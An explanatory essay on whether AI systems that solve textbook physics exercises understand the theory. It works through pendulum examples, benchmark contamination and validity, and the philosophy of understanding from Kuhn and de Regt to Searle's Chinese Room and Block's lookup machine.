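# Do AI systems that solve textbook exercises understand the theory?

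## What a textbook exercise asks for, and what it leaves open

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now correctly answer most exercises in physics and mathematics textbooks, up to graduate level. Some people think a system that can solve the exercises in a mechanics textbook understands mechanics. Others think its training included so many solved problems that it can match a new problem to an old one and reuse the method, while understanding little of the theory behind it.

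A theory, or framework, is a connected set of concepts, laws and methods that applies to an open-ended range of cases. Newtonian mechanics, the usual example, covers planets, bridges and machines that nobody has built yet. Philosophers disagree about what a theory consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Structure of Scientific Theories* reviews three views. One emphasizes axioms, another mathematical models, and the third, more loosely, many kinds of things, including scientists' practices. The rough definition above is enough to show that a theory covers much more than an exercise does.

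A textbook exercise is a problem with a known answer that can be solved with the methods of the chapter it follows. Most physics exercises are story problems, which Bralin and Rebello (2025) describe in *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics* as calculations inside a thin story about a crate or a car. Students can infer a lot about an exercise from its position in the book. For example, they know that a problem at the end of the chapter on oscillations is about oscillations.

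Teachers set exercises partly because students learn a theory by solving them. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn held that scientists solve new problems by seeing them as similar to ones already solved, which he called exemplars. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his account, students who do textbook exercises are learning to use exemplars. Teachers also set exercises as tests. The answers are already printed at the back of the book, but from a student's correct answer the teacher infers that the student could handle other cases.

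Even for people, solving a textbook exercise is weak evidence of understanding the theory. *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features* (Chi and VanLehn, 2012) describes the standard experiment, in which students learn to solve one problem, then try a second with the same underlying structure. They usually succeed only when the second problem also looks like the first. The habit behind this is to find a formula or worked example that seems to fit, put in the numbers, and write down the result, which physics teachers call "plug-and-chug".

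### One exercise, three routes

In a standard exercise, a small heavy bob hangs from a light string 1.00 metre long. Someone pulls the bob slightly to one side and lets go. How long does one full swing, there and back, take?

The answer is T = 2π√(l/g), where l is the length of the string and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. That gives 2.01 seconds. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Chapter 24 Physical Pendulum* derives the equation of motion from torque, the turning effect of a force. When the string makes an angle θ with the vertical, gravity exerts a torque of −mgl sin θ on a bob of mass m; the minus sign means that it turns the bob back towards the lowest point. Torque equals moment of inertia (resistance to being turned, here ml²) times angular acceleration, θ″. So

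ml²θ″ = −mgl sin θ, and therefore θ″ = −(g/l) sin θ.

The mass has cancelled, so a heavier bob swings no faster. For small angles in radians, sin θ is very nearly θ, so the equation becomes θ″ = −(g/l)θ. This is the equation of simple harmonic motion, in which the pull back to the centre is proportional to the displacement. Its solutions repeat every 2π√(l/g) seconds.

A solver can reach 2.01 seconds in at least three ways.

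Recall means answering from a stored solution to the same or nearly the same problem. Textbook problems often use a pendulum one metre long, and a solver that has memorized the solution to one of these problems can reproduce it.

Surface matching is choosing a method based on features, such as wording, that usually accompany it but do not make it correct. The words "string", "bob", "swing" and "how long" appear with the formula 2π√(l/g) in nearly every introductory textbook. A solver that has learned this association substitutes 1.00 for l and gets the right answer.

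Structural grasp means choosing and adapting a method based on the relations in the theory that make the method correct. A solver with structural grasp uses the pendulum formula because all the mass is at distance l from the pivot, gravity exerts the only torque, and the swing is small.

The answer sheet looks the same in all three cases. Asking for the working only partly helps, because the derivation is also in the textbooks and a solver can recall it along with the result.

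The routes give different answers when the problem changes. If a uniform rod of length d = 1.00 metre, hinged at one end, replaces the string and bob, it still hangs, swings and has a length, so the surface features still suggest 2π√(l/g), or 2.01 seconds. But the rod's mass is spread along its length. Gravity acts at the midpoint, the moment of inertia is md²/3, and the same reasoning about torque gives T = 2π√(2d/3g), or 1.64 seconds. The familiar formula's answer is more than a fifth too high. Trying to fix the formula by using the distance to the midpoint as l gives 1.42 seconds, which is also wrong. Getting the right number requires redoing the torque argument or knowing its result for this case.

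Other changes don't alter the apparatus. If the original bob is released at 60 degrees, for example, sin θ ≈ θ no longer holds. To a first correction, the period is 2π√(l/g)(1 + θ₀²/16), where θ₀ is the starting angle, so the swing takes about 7 per cent longer. How small the angle must be depends on the purpose. The University of Central Florida's *Chapter 16 Oscillatory Motion and Waves* uses a pendulum to measure g to five digits, and says the swing should stay below about half a degree for this precision.

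In an even subtler case from MIT OpenCourseWare, a disc hangs at the end of a rod, first fixed to it and then mounted on a frictionless bearing. The two pendulums look identical, but the disc on the bearing doesn't turn as the rod swings. This removes one term from the moment of inertia and shortens the period.

A right answer about the rod would be better evidence of structural understanding than a right answer about the string. It would not be conclusive, because the rod is a worked example in the MIT chapter, so a solver might have stored that solution too.

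### Experts recognise patterns too

People often put the question about AI as pattern-matching against understanding. The contrast is a loose one, because experts match patterns constantly.

The classic evidence comes from *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981). Eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted 24 mechanics problems from a standard textbook by solution method, without using pencil and paper. The undergraduates grouped problems that shared objects or keywords, such as blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped them by the law that governs the solution, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law. In a follow-up, a novice who had passed the course matched problems by surface features, filing two under conservation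 of energy because their wording was all about energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum.

The experts were also recognising features of the problems. When two physicists thought aloud over 20 problems, one of them named a candidate principle after reading, on average, a fifth of the text. The two cited features such as a "before and after situation" or the absence of external forces. The reader usually has to derive such features from what is stated in the problem. Chi and colleagues call them second-order features and connect the skill of recognising them with research on chess, where strong players remember many board patterns. Experts and novices start from much the same words. In a separate task, both groups circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, and the experts' choices were almost always a subset of the novices'.

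These were small groups, and the result is less reliable than its fame suggests. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, report that attempts to replicate the study frequently fail, because whether experts can be told from novices depends heavily on which problems the researchers use. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts relied mainly on deep structure but did clearly worse when surface similarity interfered.

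So saying that a solver, human or machine, "only" matches patterns settles little unless we know which pattern it follows. It may follow a pattern in the wording that usually accompanies the right method, or one in the physical relations that makes the method right.

### How a language model is made, and how it answers

The way developers make language models is a particular reason to take recall and surface matching seriously. Most companies do not publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the making of a mid-sized model.

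In the first stage, the developers train the model to predict text. They run it over up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point adjust its internal numbers to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The text includes web pages, academic PDFs, computer code, web pages that teach mathematics, and Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks. A second stage of 100 billion tokens concentrates on what the developers most want the model to do well. About a fifth of it is synthetic mathematics material, and a smaller part is "thinking traces", written-out reasoning that leads up to an answer.

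Developers also train models directly on exercises. In *MegaScience*, Fan, Wang and Liu (2025) built a training set of about 650,000 questions with reference answers, more than any student has ever done. The questions came from about 12,000 university textbooks, 1,685 of them in physics.

Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a program rewards the good ones. Textbook-style problems suit this well because a program can check the result. In the procedure that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model makes 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, mainly for a final answer that matches the known one, plus a part for keeping to the required format. The program then computes

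Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive Aᵢ become more probable and those with a negative Aᵢ less so. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the reasoning is sound. Even so, over the course of training the model came to write much longer solutions, in which it checked steps, went back and tried alternatives, and its accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

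The finished model answers the way it trained, one token at a time, with each token depending on everything before it. A reasoning model given the pendulum exercise first writes a trace, perhaps stating the torque equation, making the small-angle approximation, finding the period, and then checking the units. Each line becomes input for the next, so the trace serves some of the same purposes as a student's scrap paper.

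This training does not settle which method a model uses. Like the answer sheet, the reward does not distinguish between recall, surface matching and structural grasp when they produce the right number. But a shortcut that fails on some of the training problems loses reward on those problems, so a sufficiently varied set should favour methods that work more widely. Learning from solved examples does not count against a solver either. Bralin and Rebello point to extensive research on the "worked-example effect", which finds that students benefit from studying detailed solutions.

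### What a score is evidence of

Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 445 AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles that introduced them offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. When researchers report results, they mostly treat a benchmark score as if it were the capability itself, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

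Whether a test is valid depends on what its scores are used to claim. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, as their worked example. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but are more cautious about inferring "logical reasoning" from that performance. Similarly, a high score on exercises like the pendulum one is good evidence that a system can solve such exercises, but weaker evidence that it grasps Newtonian mechanics.

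Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, most weakens the case that solving textbook exercises shows understanding. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that even after the exact test questions are found and deleted, paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data can still point to the answers. When Fan and colleagues compared their textbook questions with the main scientific and mathematical benchmarks, they removed about 77,000 of 729,000 as paraphrases of test items.

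Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded equivalents of test problems in the training data of Olmo 3. They found at least one for 76 per cent of the problems in one programming test and for every problem in another. No single standard filter caught more than 6.5 per cent of the matching pairs. They then trained the model on one half of a reasoning test, using either the original items or reworded versions, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Its accuracy on a related test did not change, but that is weak evidence because the model was close to guessing there. These tests covered programming and reasoning, not physics. The gain on the unseen half cannot come from recalling those items. The model seems instead to have learned a method that works only on one family of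 problems, and a clean set of unseen questions from the same family would not reveal that limit.

Recall is enough for a teacher who wants an answer key for next week's problem set, but anyone who wants to use such a system on a case that is not in a book has to know whether its competence carries over. An employer can hire an engineer on the strength of exam results because nobody can memorise the solutions to half a million problems, so a good mark on a few dozen has to come from something more general. That reasoning does not apply to a language model. If someone asks how fast a heavy sign will swing from its hinge, a system that works by surface matching will use the pendulum formula and set out the steps as fluently as it did for the string and bob, with nothing on the page to show that the formula does not apply. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit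 from Language Agents?*, count deciding when to replace sin θ by θ among the central skills of theoretical physics, and they object that most physics benchmarks consist of exam-like problems with a single definite answer.

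## What it is to understand a theory

Newton's laws don't specify how small an angle must be before sin θ can be treated as equal to θ, so the physicist has to judge. Such judgement is central to the account of scientific understanding that the Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt has developed since the early 2000s, at first with Dennis Dieks. Many earlier philosophers of science did not study understanding. Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the modern theory of explanation, regarded it as a psychological by-product of science and therefore irrelevant to philosophy, as *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) recounts.

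De Regt distinguishes three things that people call understanding, which Van Camp (2013), in *Explaining understanding (or understanding explanation)*, lists as the feeling of understanding, understanding a theory, and understanding a phenomenon. The feeling is the "aha" that often comes with working something out, and it is a poor guide to the other two. As a child, Van Camp believed that Santa Claus brought the presents. The "aha" of learning the truth has long since faded, but the understanding remains. *Understanding Physics* (2021) reports the philosopher J. D. Trout's argument that scientists throughout history have felt sure of false explanations. Whether a system that feels nothing could understand anything is a separate question.

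Understanding a phenomenon means having an explanation of it. A pendulum clock, for example, runs slow in hot weather because its metal rod expands and a longer pendulum takes longer to swing. Understanding a theory means being able to use it, and de Regt holds that understanding a phenomenon depends on understanding a theory. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of this view, in which scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. Intelligibility is the value that scientists place on the qualities of a theory that make it easier for them to use, so it depends on their skills as well as on the theory. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin's test of understanding in physics was whether one could make a mechanical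 model of the subject. De Regt notes in *Kelvin's dictum revived* that quantum theory ended this as a general standard, though mechanical models still help in other fields.

Scientists need intelligible theories because they have to work out how to apply them. To explain how something swings, a physicist builds a simplified model of it and decides whether to ignore the string's weight, its stretch and the air. Those decisions don't follow from the theory or the data alone. In a textbook exercise, the author has already made them by describing the string as "light" and the bob as "small" and "heavy", and by having someone pull it "slightly" to one side. On de Regt's account, the answer of 2.01 seconds shows that the solver can calculate within a model that somebody else built, but not that the solver could have built it.

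### Seeing what follows without calculating

De Regt counts a theory as intelligible if scientists can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it "without performing exact calculations". Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, repeats de Regt's example, which comes from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Suppose a gas consists of many particles that fly about faster when the gas is hotter. Heating the gas in a closed container then makes the particles hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. The argument contains no numbers, but anyone who can make it has some insight into how the theory works.

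Someone who finds mechanics intelligible in this sense can say a good deal about a pendulum without calculating anything. A longer string makes the swing slower, and so does moving the pendulum to the Moon, where gravity is weaker. A rod swings faster than a bob on a string of the same length, because much of its mass is closer to the hinge. A wide swing takes longer than a narrow one, because sin θ grows more slowly than θ, so the pull back to the centre is weaker than in the simple formula. A solver can calculate the answer of 2.01 seconds without recognizing any of these relationships.

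De Regt and colleagues call the criterion a sufficient condition for intelligibility, not a necessary one, so a solver who fails it may still find the theory intelligible in another way. They expect other criteria to apply in other fields. Even within astrophysics, some scientists follow a computer simulation by picturing how the star or galaxy evolves, while others want an elaborate derivation.

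Newman (2015), in *Theoretical Understanding in Science*, tries to turn the criterion into a full definition. Newman starts from exams, because people show that they understand a subject such as introductory quantum mechanics largely by passing them. But a student can pass by plugging numbers into formulas, so Newman follows de Regt and counts only qualitative problems. On this definition, someone understands a theory if and only if they can reliably use its principles to reason step by step to the solutions of such problems. One of Newman's examples is what would happen to the Earth if the Sun collapsed into a black hole. The Earth would stay in its orbit rather than fall in, because the gravitational force depends on the two masses and the distance between them, and the collapse changes none of these. Another example is what happens to the upward push on an inflated balloon as a heavy rock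 drags it down through water. The push decreases, because the growing pressure squeezes the balloon and it displaces less water.

Qualitative questions can't be answered by blind calculation, but they can still be answered from memory. Newman concedes that a reader who has met one of the questions before probably just remembers the answer, and sets such cases aside. This is hard to do for a language model, because Newman took the questions from a physics-teaching website and printed the answers in a footnote. A model trained on web pages and academic papers may well have seen both.

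Asking for an explanation instead of a prediction can make an exercise easier. Suppose someone drops a cannonball and a tennis ball from the same height. A novice asked to explain why they land together can just name Newton's law of gravitation, which Newman thinks anyone can learn to do from past examples. A novice asked which lands first has to apply the law to both balls and see that each ball's mass cancels out.

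The criterion needs some adjustment for mathematics, where De Regt and colleagues suggest that definitions take the place of the theory and theorems take the place of the phenomena. A good way of looking at a concept makes its consequences easy to see. For example, someone who sees every vector as a combination of a few basis vectors can see why any two real vector spaces with the same finite dimension have the same structure. Only some proofs show why a theorem is true, so a student who hands in a correct proof has not necessarily seen why the theorem holds.

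### Learning a theory from its problems

Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that students never learn laws in isolation, and he developed the point in a 1969 postscript. In his view, students at first, and for some time afterwards, learn about nature by doing problems, and without the problems the laws would have little content. After a great many problems, one more may add only fluency. Kuhn thought that most philosophers had misunderstood what exercises are for, because they assumed that a student first learns the theory and some rules for applying it, and then does problems to become fluent.

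Kuhn's example is Newton's second law, f = ma, which he calls a law-sketch because physicists rarely calculate with it as it stands. For a falling body it becomes mg = ms″, where s is the distance fallen. For a simple pendulum it becomes mg sin θ = −mlθ″. For two weights joined by springs it becomes a pair of equations, and for a gyroscope the result hardly looks like f = ma. A student who has memorized f = ma still has to learn to pick out the forces, masses and accelerations in an unfamiliar situation and write down the version of the law that suits it, often one the student has never seen.

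Students often say that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the problems at the end. The difficulty usually disappears when the student sees, alone or with a teacher's help, that the problem is like one they have already solved. Kuhn thought that the main thing students gain from exercises is the ability to see many situations as like each other and as cases for the same law.

He found the same process in the history of mechanics. Galileo discovered that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to its original height on a second slope of any steepness. He learned to see a pendulum in the same way, with the bob falling along one half of its arc and climbing to the same height on the other.

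Christiaan Huygens then studied pendulums whose mass is spread out, like the hinged rod. He imagined the body as many small Galilean pendulums fastened together, and supposed that they separated in mid-swing. Each piece would then rise to its own height, but their common centre of gravity would rise only to the height from which it had fallen.

In modern symbols, a body with speed v can rise through a height v²/2g. Suppose a rod of length d starts from rest at an angle θ₀ and is turning at ω radians per second as it passes the lowest point. A piece at distance x from the hinge moves at speed ωx, so if it came free and headed upwards it would rise ω²x²/2g. The average of x² along the rod is d²/3, so the centre of gravity of all the pieces would rise ω²d²/6g. It has fallen (d/2)(1 − cos θ₀). Setting the fall equal to the rise gives

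ω² = 3g(1 − cos θ₀)/d.

The same reasoning for a bob on a string of length l gives

ω² = 2g(1 − cos θ₀)/l.

The two are equal when l = 2d/3, and the same argument holds at every other point of the swing. A rod 1.00 metre long therefore has the same period as a bob on a 0.67-metre string. That period is 1.64 seconds, which matches the result of the torque argument.

Daniel Bernoulli extended the idea to water. The question was how fast water flows out of a hole in a tank. The nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell likewise traced Bernoulli's *Hydrodynamica* of 1738 to the principle that Huygens had used. Suppose the tank is wide, holds a mass M of water, and has a small hole at a depth h below the surface. In a brief moment a small mass m flows out and the level drops slightly. The effect is the same as if a mass m had moved from the surface down to the hole, so the centre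 of gravity of all the water sinks by mh/M. Now imagine, as Huygens did, that every particle is free to rise as far as its speed will carry it. The water that has just left at speed v would rise v²/2g. The rest is hardly moving and would hardly rise. The centre of gravity would therefore rise by (m/M)(v²/2g). Setting the two equal,

mh/M = (m/M)(v²/2g), and therefore v²/2g = h.

Water from a hole one metre below the surface comes out at about 4.4 metres per second, as fast as a stone that has fallen one metre.

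The same law covers a pendulum, a leaking tank and Galileo's slopes, though no list of their visible features would group them together. In the eighteenth century it was usually stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent", and Kuhn calls those words, taken alone, "virtually impotent". A reader may know every word and still be unable to use the law, because they have not learned to find the descents and ascents in a pendulum or a tank of water. People learn to do this from words and examples together. Kuhn borrows Michael Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" for what they learn, which comes from doing science rather than from acquiring rules for doing it.

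Some critics objected that this made science rest on private intuition. Kuhn replied that the intuitions belong to a whole trained community, which has tested them, and that they are open to analysis. He was experimenting with a computer program to study them. He denied that a physicist recognises a familiar kind of problem by checking it against criteria, and compared this recognition to perception. People recognise their mother on sight, and look for criteria only when something seems wrong, such as the colour of her hair. In the same way, a physicist looking into a cloud chamber sees the tracks of electrons, where a layman sees droplets and has to work out what they mean.

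On Kuhn's view, mastering a theory consists largely of learning to solve exercises. A student who solves the rod problem by seeing the rod as a collection of bobs has done, on a small scale, what Huygens did. Kuhn's view also suggests that training language models on hundreds of thousands of solved problems is more like education than cheating. But by his standards the education would be incomplete, because his exemplars include laboratory instruments as well as written problems, and he did not think words alone could teach what exemplars teach.

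### When the chapter has done the sorting

All this assumes that the solver finds the resemblance. In a textbook, the chapter heading often supplies it.

Kuhn says exemplars teach students to recognise a situation as like some earlier ones and unlike others. Students who have only solved problems sorted by chapter have practised part of this. They have had to find the forces and masses in each new problem and adapt the law, but they have never had to decide which law to start from. Suppose they now have to find, without a chapter heading to guide them, the speed of a bullet that lodges in a hanging block of wood and makes it swing up through a height h. The diagram shows a pendulum, but the formula for a pendulum's period doesn't help here. They need conservation of momentum for the impact, and can use v²/2g = h, where v is the block's speed just after the impact, only for the rise that follows.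 Mechanical energy is not conserved during the impact, because most of the bullet's kinetic energy turns into heat.

Kuhn's account therefore gives no grounds for saying that such students have mastered the theory. He never discusses them directly, perhaps because a scientist's training does not stop at sorted problems. He observes that between the first year and the doctorate the problems become "more complex and less completely precedented". Chi and colleagues had physicists and undergraduates sort a mixed pile of problems, which tested the step that a chapter heading lets students skip. An exercise typed into a chatbot on its own also lacks the heading, but its wording may still reveal the method.

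The problems a person learns to solve also affect what they take the concepts to mean. Kuhn describes an investigator who asked a distinguished physicist and an eminent chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases. The physicist said no, because it has no molecular spectrum.

Kuhn and de Regt would judge some solvers differently. A student might calculate the rod's period correctly but be unable to say beforehand whether it would swing faster or slower than a bob on a string of equal length. By Kuhn's standard, this student has carried a known solution over to a new case, which is most of what there is to learn. For de Regt the calculation is not enough, because a student can get it right without finding the theory any less opaque. Another student may see at once that the rod must swing faster but be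 unable to calculate its period of 1.64 seconds. This student has the kind of insight de Regt describes but has not learned to write the law for the case. Still, both philosophers treat understanding a theory as a skill in using it, which puts them closer to each other than to the view that understanding a theory means knowing its statements. An ordinary numerical exercise tests Kuhn's version of the skill if the exercise is new and unsorted, but it hardly tests de Regt's.

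### Control, connections and compression

Van Camp objects that de Regt only moves the question back a step, because we still need to know what about a person enables them to foresee a theory's consequences. Several other accounts of understanding offer an answer.

On Alison Hills's account, understanding why something is so consists of a set of abilities that give a person control over the relation between a fact and the reason for it. Someone can know the reason without having these abilities. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, repeats the standard example of a child who has heard that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child knows why the house burned down but cannot explain how wiring could do that. For Hills, a person who understands can give the explanation, infer the fact from the reason, and do the same in similar cases. For example, a heavier pendulum bob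 swings no faster because extra mass increases the turning effect of gravity and the resistance to being turned in the same proportion. Someone who understands this can explain it, and can also see that a swinging rod would keep the same period if it were made of denser metal. Solving the numerical exercise requires neither ability, and shows at most that the solver can get from the given conditions to a result.

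Kareem Khalifa has opposed accounts of this kind, arguing that understanding is simply knowledge of an explanation. According to Kitajima, Khalifa has since granted that such knowledge requires explanatory abilities, so the two sides now disagree less.

Jonathan Kvanvig, Stephen Grimm and Catherine Elgin put more weight on grasping how things are connected. Kvanvig emphasises seeing how the parts of a body of information support and explain one another. Grimm stresses how one thing depends on another, and Elgin allows understanding to include useful falsehoods, such as a pendulum bob with no size. Van Camp similarly proposes that to understand something is to fit it into a framework of knowledge and recognise the connections.

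A weight bouncing on a spring, for example, obeys x″ = −(k/m)x, where x is the displacement, k the stiffness of the spring and m the mass of the weight. This has the same form as the equation for a pendulum's small swings, θ″ = −(g/l)θ, where θ is the angle, g the acceleration due to gravity and l the pendulum's length. Mass matters for the spring but not for the pendulum, because the pull back to the centre grows in proportion to the mass of the bob, while a spring pulls no harder on a heavier weight at the same displacement. A student can solve many textbook exercises of both kinds by learning a separate habit for each, without noticing the likeness or the reason for the difference.

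Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher tied understanding to unification. For Friedman, science increases understanding by reducing the number of facts that people have to accept without explanation. For Kitcher, it does so by deriving many results from a few patterns of argument, as the principle about descent and ascent does for slopes, rods and tanks. Daniel Wilkenfeld's more recent version is based on compression. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* that, on this view, if two people can produce the same information about a subject, the one who has to store less understands it better. They think this applies to AI systems as well as to people.

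A solver could store separate formulas for the string, the rod and the disc on its bearing, or it could store the torque argument and derive all three. The test score would be the same, because it depends on what the solver produces, not how much it stores. But shortness is not enough, because the formula 2π√(l/g) is shorter than the torque argument, yet nobody can work out from it why it holds or when it fails. Wei argues more generally that a useful compression has to keep enough information to support an explanation.

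### Knowing what would change the answer

James Woodward and Michael Strevens connect explanation with what makes a difference. On Woodward's view, an explanation allows people to say what would have happened if things had been different. Strevens starts from the causes of an event and removes every detail that the event did not depend on. For the period of a pendulum's small swing, this removes the colour and mass of the bob and leaves the length of the string and the strength of gravity.

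This suggests a rough measure of understanding, which Petri Ylikoski sets out in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*. Other things being equal, people understand a phenomenon better when they can predict it more precisely and in a wider range of circumstances. Ylikoski adds that prediction is only one criterion, and that in science people must also be able to explain. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* makes a similar point with an imaginary oracle whose predictions are always true, which scientists would find enormously useful but would not be satisfied with.

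The pendulum formula gives its user some of this knowledge. If the string were twice as long, the swing would take 2.84 seconds, and if the bob were heavier, the time would not change. But the user cannot learn from the formula that it fails for a wide swing or a rod. An exercise with one string and one small angle tests a single point well inside the range where the formula works. Of these accounts, difference-making is closest to what structural grasp means here, and it gives the clearest reason to change the exercise and check whether the solver's answer changes correctly.

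The causal account fits mathematics less well. No one can vary a number's properties in an experiment and watch a theorem fail, and de Regt and colleagues name mathematics as the obvious exception to the spread of causal explanation across the sciences. Unification and compression apply to algebra as easily as to mechanics. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, try to reconcile the causal and unifying accounts by treating each as describing one way explanations provide understanding. Which of them makes a theory intelligible then depends on the context.

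The accounts also disagree about whether someone who understands a theory must be able to explain what they understand. Kuhn's trained physicist sees that a problem is like an earlier one but may be unable to list the similarities. Hills and Ylikoski ask for an explanation. If Kuhn is right, a solver who gets new problems right but explains them badly may still have mastered the theory. A fluent explanation from someone with little skill at solving problems should count for little on any of these views, since a person can memorize an explanation as easily as an answer.

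They disagree about truth as well. De Regt, who treats understanding as a skill, argues in *Scientific understanding truth or dare* that a theory can provide it without being true. Van Camp replies that someone could then understand the sunrise through a theory that invisible fairies pull the Sun around, as long as it gave the right predictions. A reviewer of de Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews has a similar worry about just-so stories. Whether a theory is true matters a great deal for understanding nature, but less for understanding the theory. Newman requires only that the answers be correct according to the theory, which is sensible, since Newtonian mechanics is only approximately true and people can plainly understand it.

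The disagreement that matters most for interpreting test scores is whether understanding is the ability to perform well or something that produces that ability. According to Van Camp, Ylikoski holds that people who assess someone's understanding are checking whether that person can perform to a certain standard, not guessing what is in the person's head. On that view, a wide enough range of correct performances is enough to show that the person understands. Van Camp thinks that passing an exam demonstrates understanding but that the understanding itself is an underlying state, and adds that people can hold a computer to the same standards without concluding that it understands. If Van Camp is right, correct answers are evidence of understanding, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced them.

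## Whether right answers could ever be enough

Ylikoski and Van Camp disagree about whether understanding is just performing well over a wide enough range. Two thought experiments have shaped the debate on this question since about 1980. Each describes a system that gives faultless answers but, according to the philosopher who devised the experiment, understands nothing.

### The Chinese Room

Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had built to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People infer that he did not eat it, although the story does not mention this. Schank's programs could draw the same conclusion from stored information about restaurants, and some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the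 story.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch by shape alone, and a third, with more rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

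Searle imagines that the rules eventually become so good that people outside cannot tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's, though he still understands no Chinese. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, so he concludes that running the program is not enough for understanding. This conclusion does not depend on the details of Schank's program, because a person could follow the rules of any program in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates this narrow conclusion from Searle's broader one, that minds must result from biological processes.

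The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Some critics say that he would then contain two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that the two differ, because in English the man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while in Chinese he knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that if turning inputs into suitable outputs were enough for the Chinese subsystem to understand, the man's stomach would understand too.

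Searle is right that his critics cannot settle the matter by pointing to the good answers, since they are arguing about whether good answers are enough. But he assumes that no process inside a person can understand something the person does not, which is doubtful. People judge distance partly by comparing the images from their two eyes, but most could not say how the comparison works. A man who follows millions of memorised rules may likewise be unable to say what the rules achieve together. The thought experiment shows that whoever carries out the steps need not understand Chinese, but it leaves open whether anything else does.

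Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs, to connect its symbols with things in the world. Searle replied that the man in the room would only receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from the camera. When critics proposed simulating every neuron of a Chinese speaker, he imagined the man opening and closing valves in a vast system of water pipes, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything. In his view, understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines, and he leaves it to science to find out whether other materials could do the same.

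Suppose the texts in Searle's Chinese room are mechanics exercises. If the man's rulebook only lists solved problems, he will fail an exercise about a hinged rod unless it is in the list, but he will get it right if the rules amount to adding up torques. Searle would say that the man does not understand in either case, so his argument cannot be used to distinguish recall from a grasp of structure, and no exam result could count for or against it.

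### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block's thought experiment bears more directly on exams, because his judgment of the system depends on how it finds its answers. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) starts from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block refines the idea behind the test into the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

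He then imagines programmers with a very large grant who list every conversation that people could type in an hour where at least one side makes sense. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.

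This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers thought of every reply in advance, so the intelligence is theirs. He compares the machine to a chess player who takes on two grandmasters at once and plays each one's moves against the other. The player's games look brilliant to anyone who doesn't know how he chooses his moves.

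Block accepts that an intelligent being could work differently from people. If friendly and cultured Martians processed information quite differently from humans, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He excludes only certain kinds of process, such as looking up replies that somebody else prepared.

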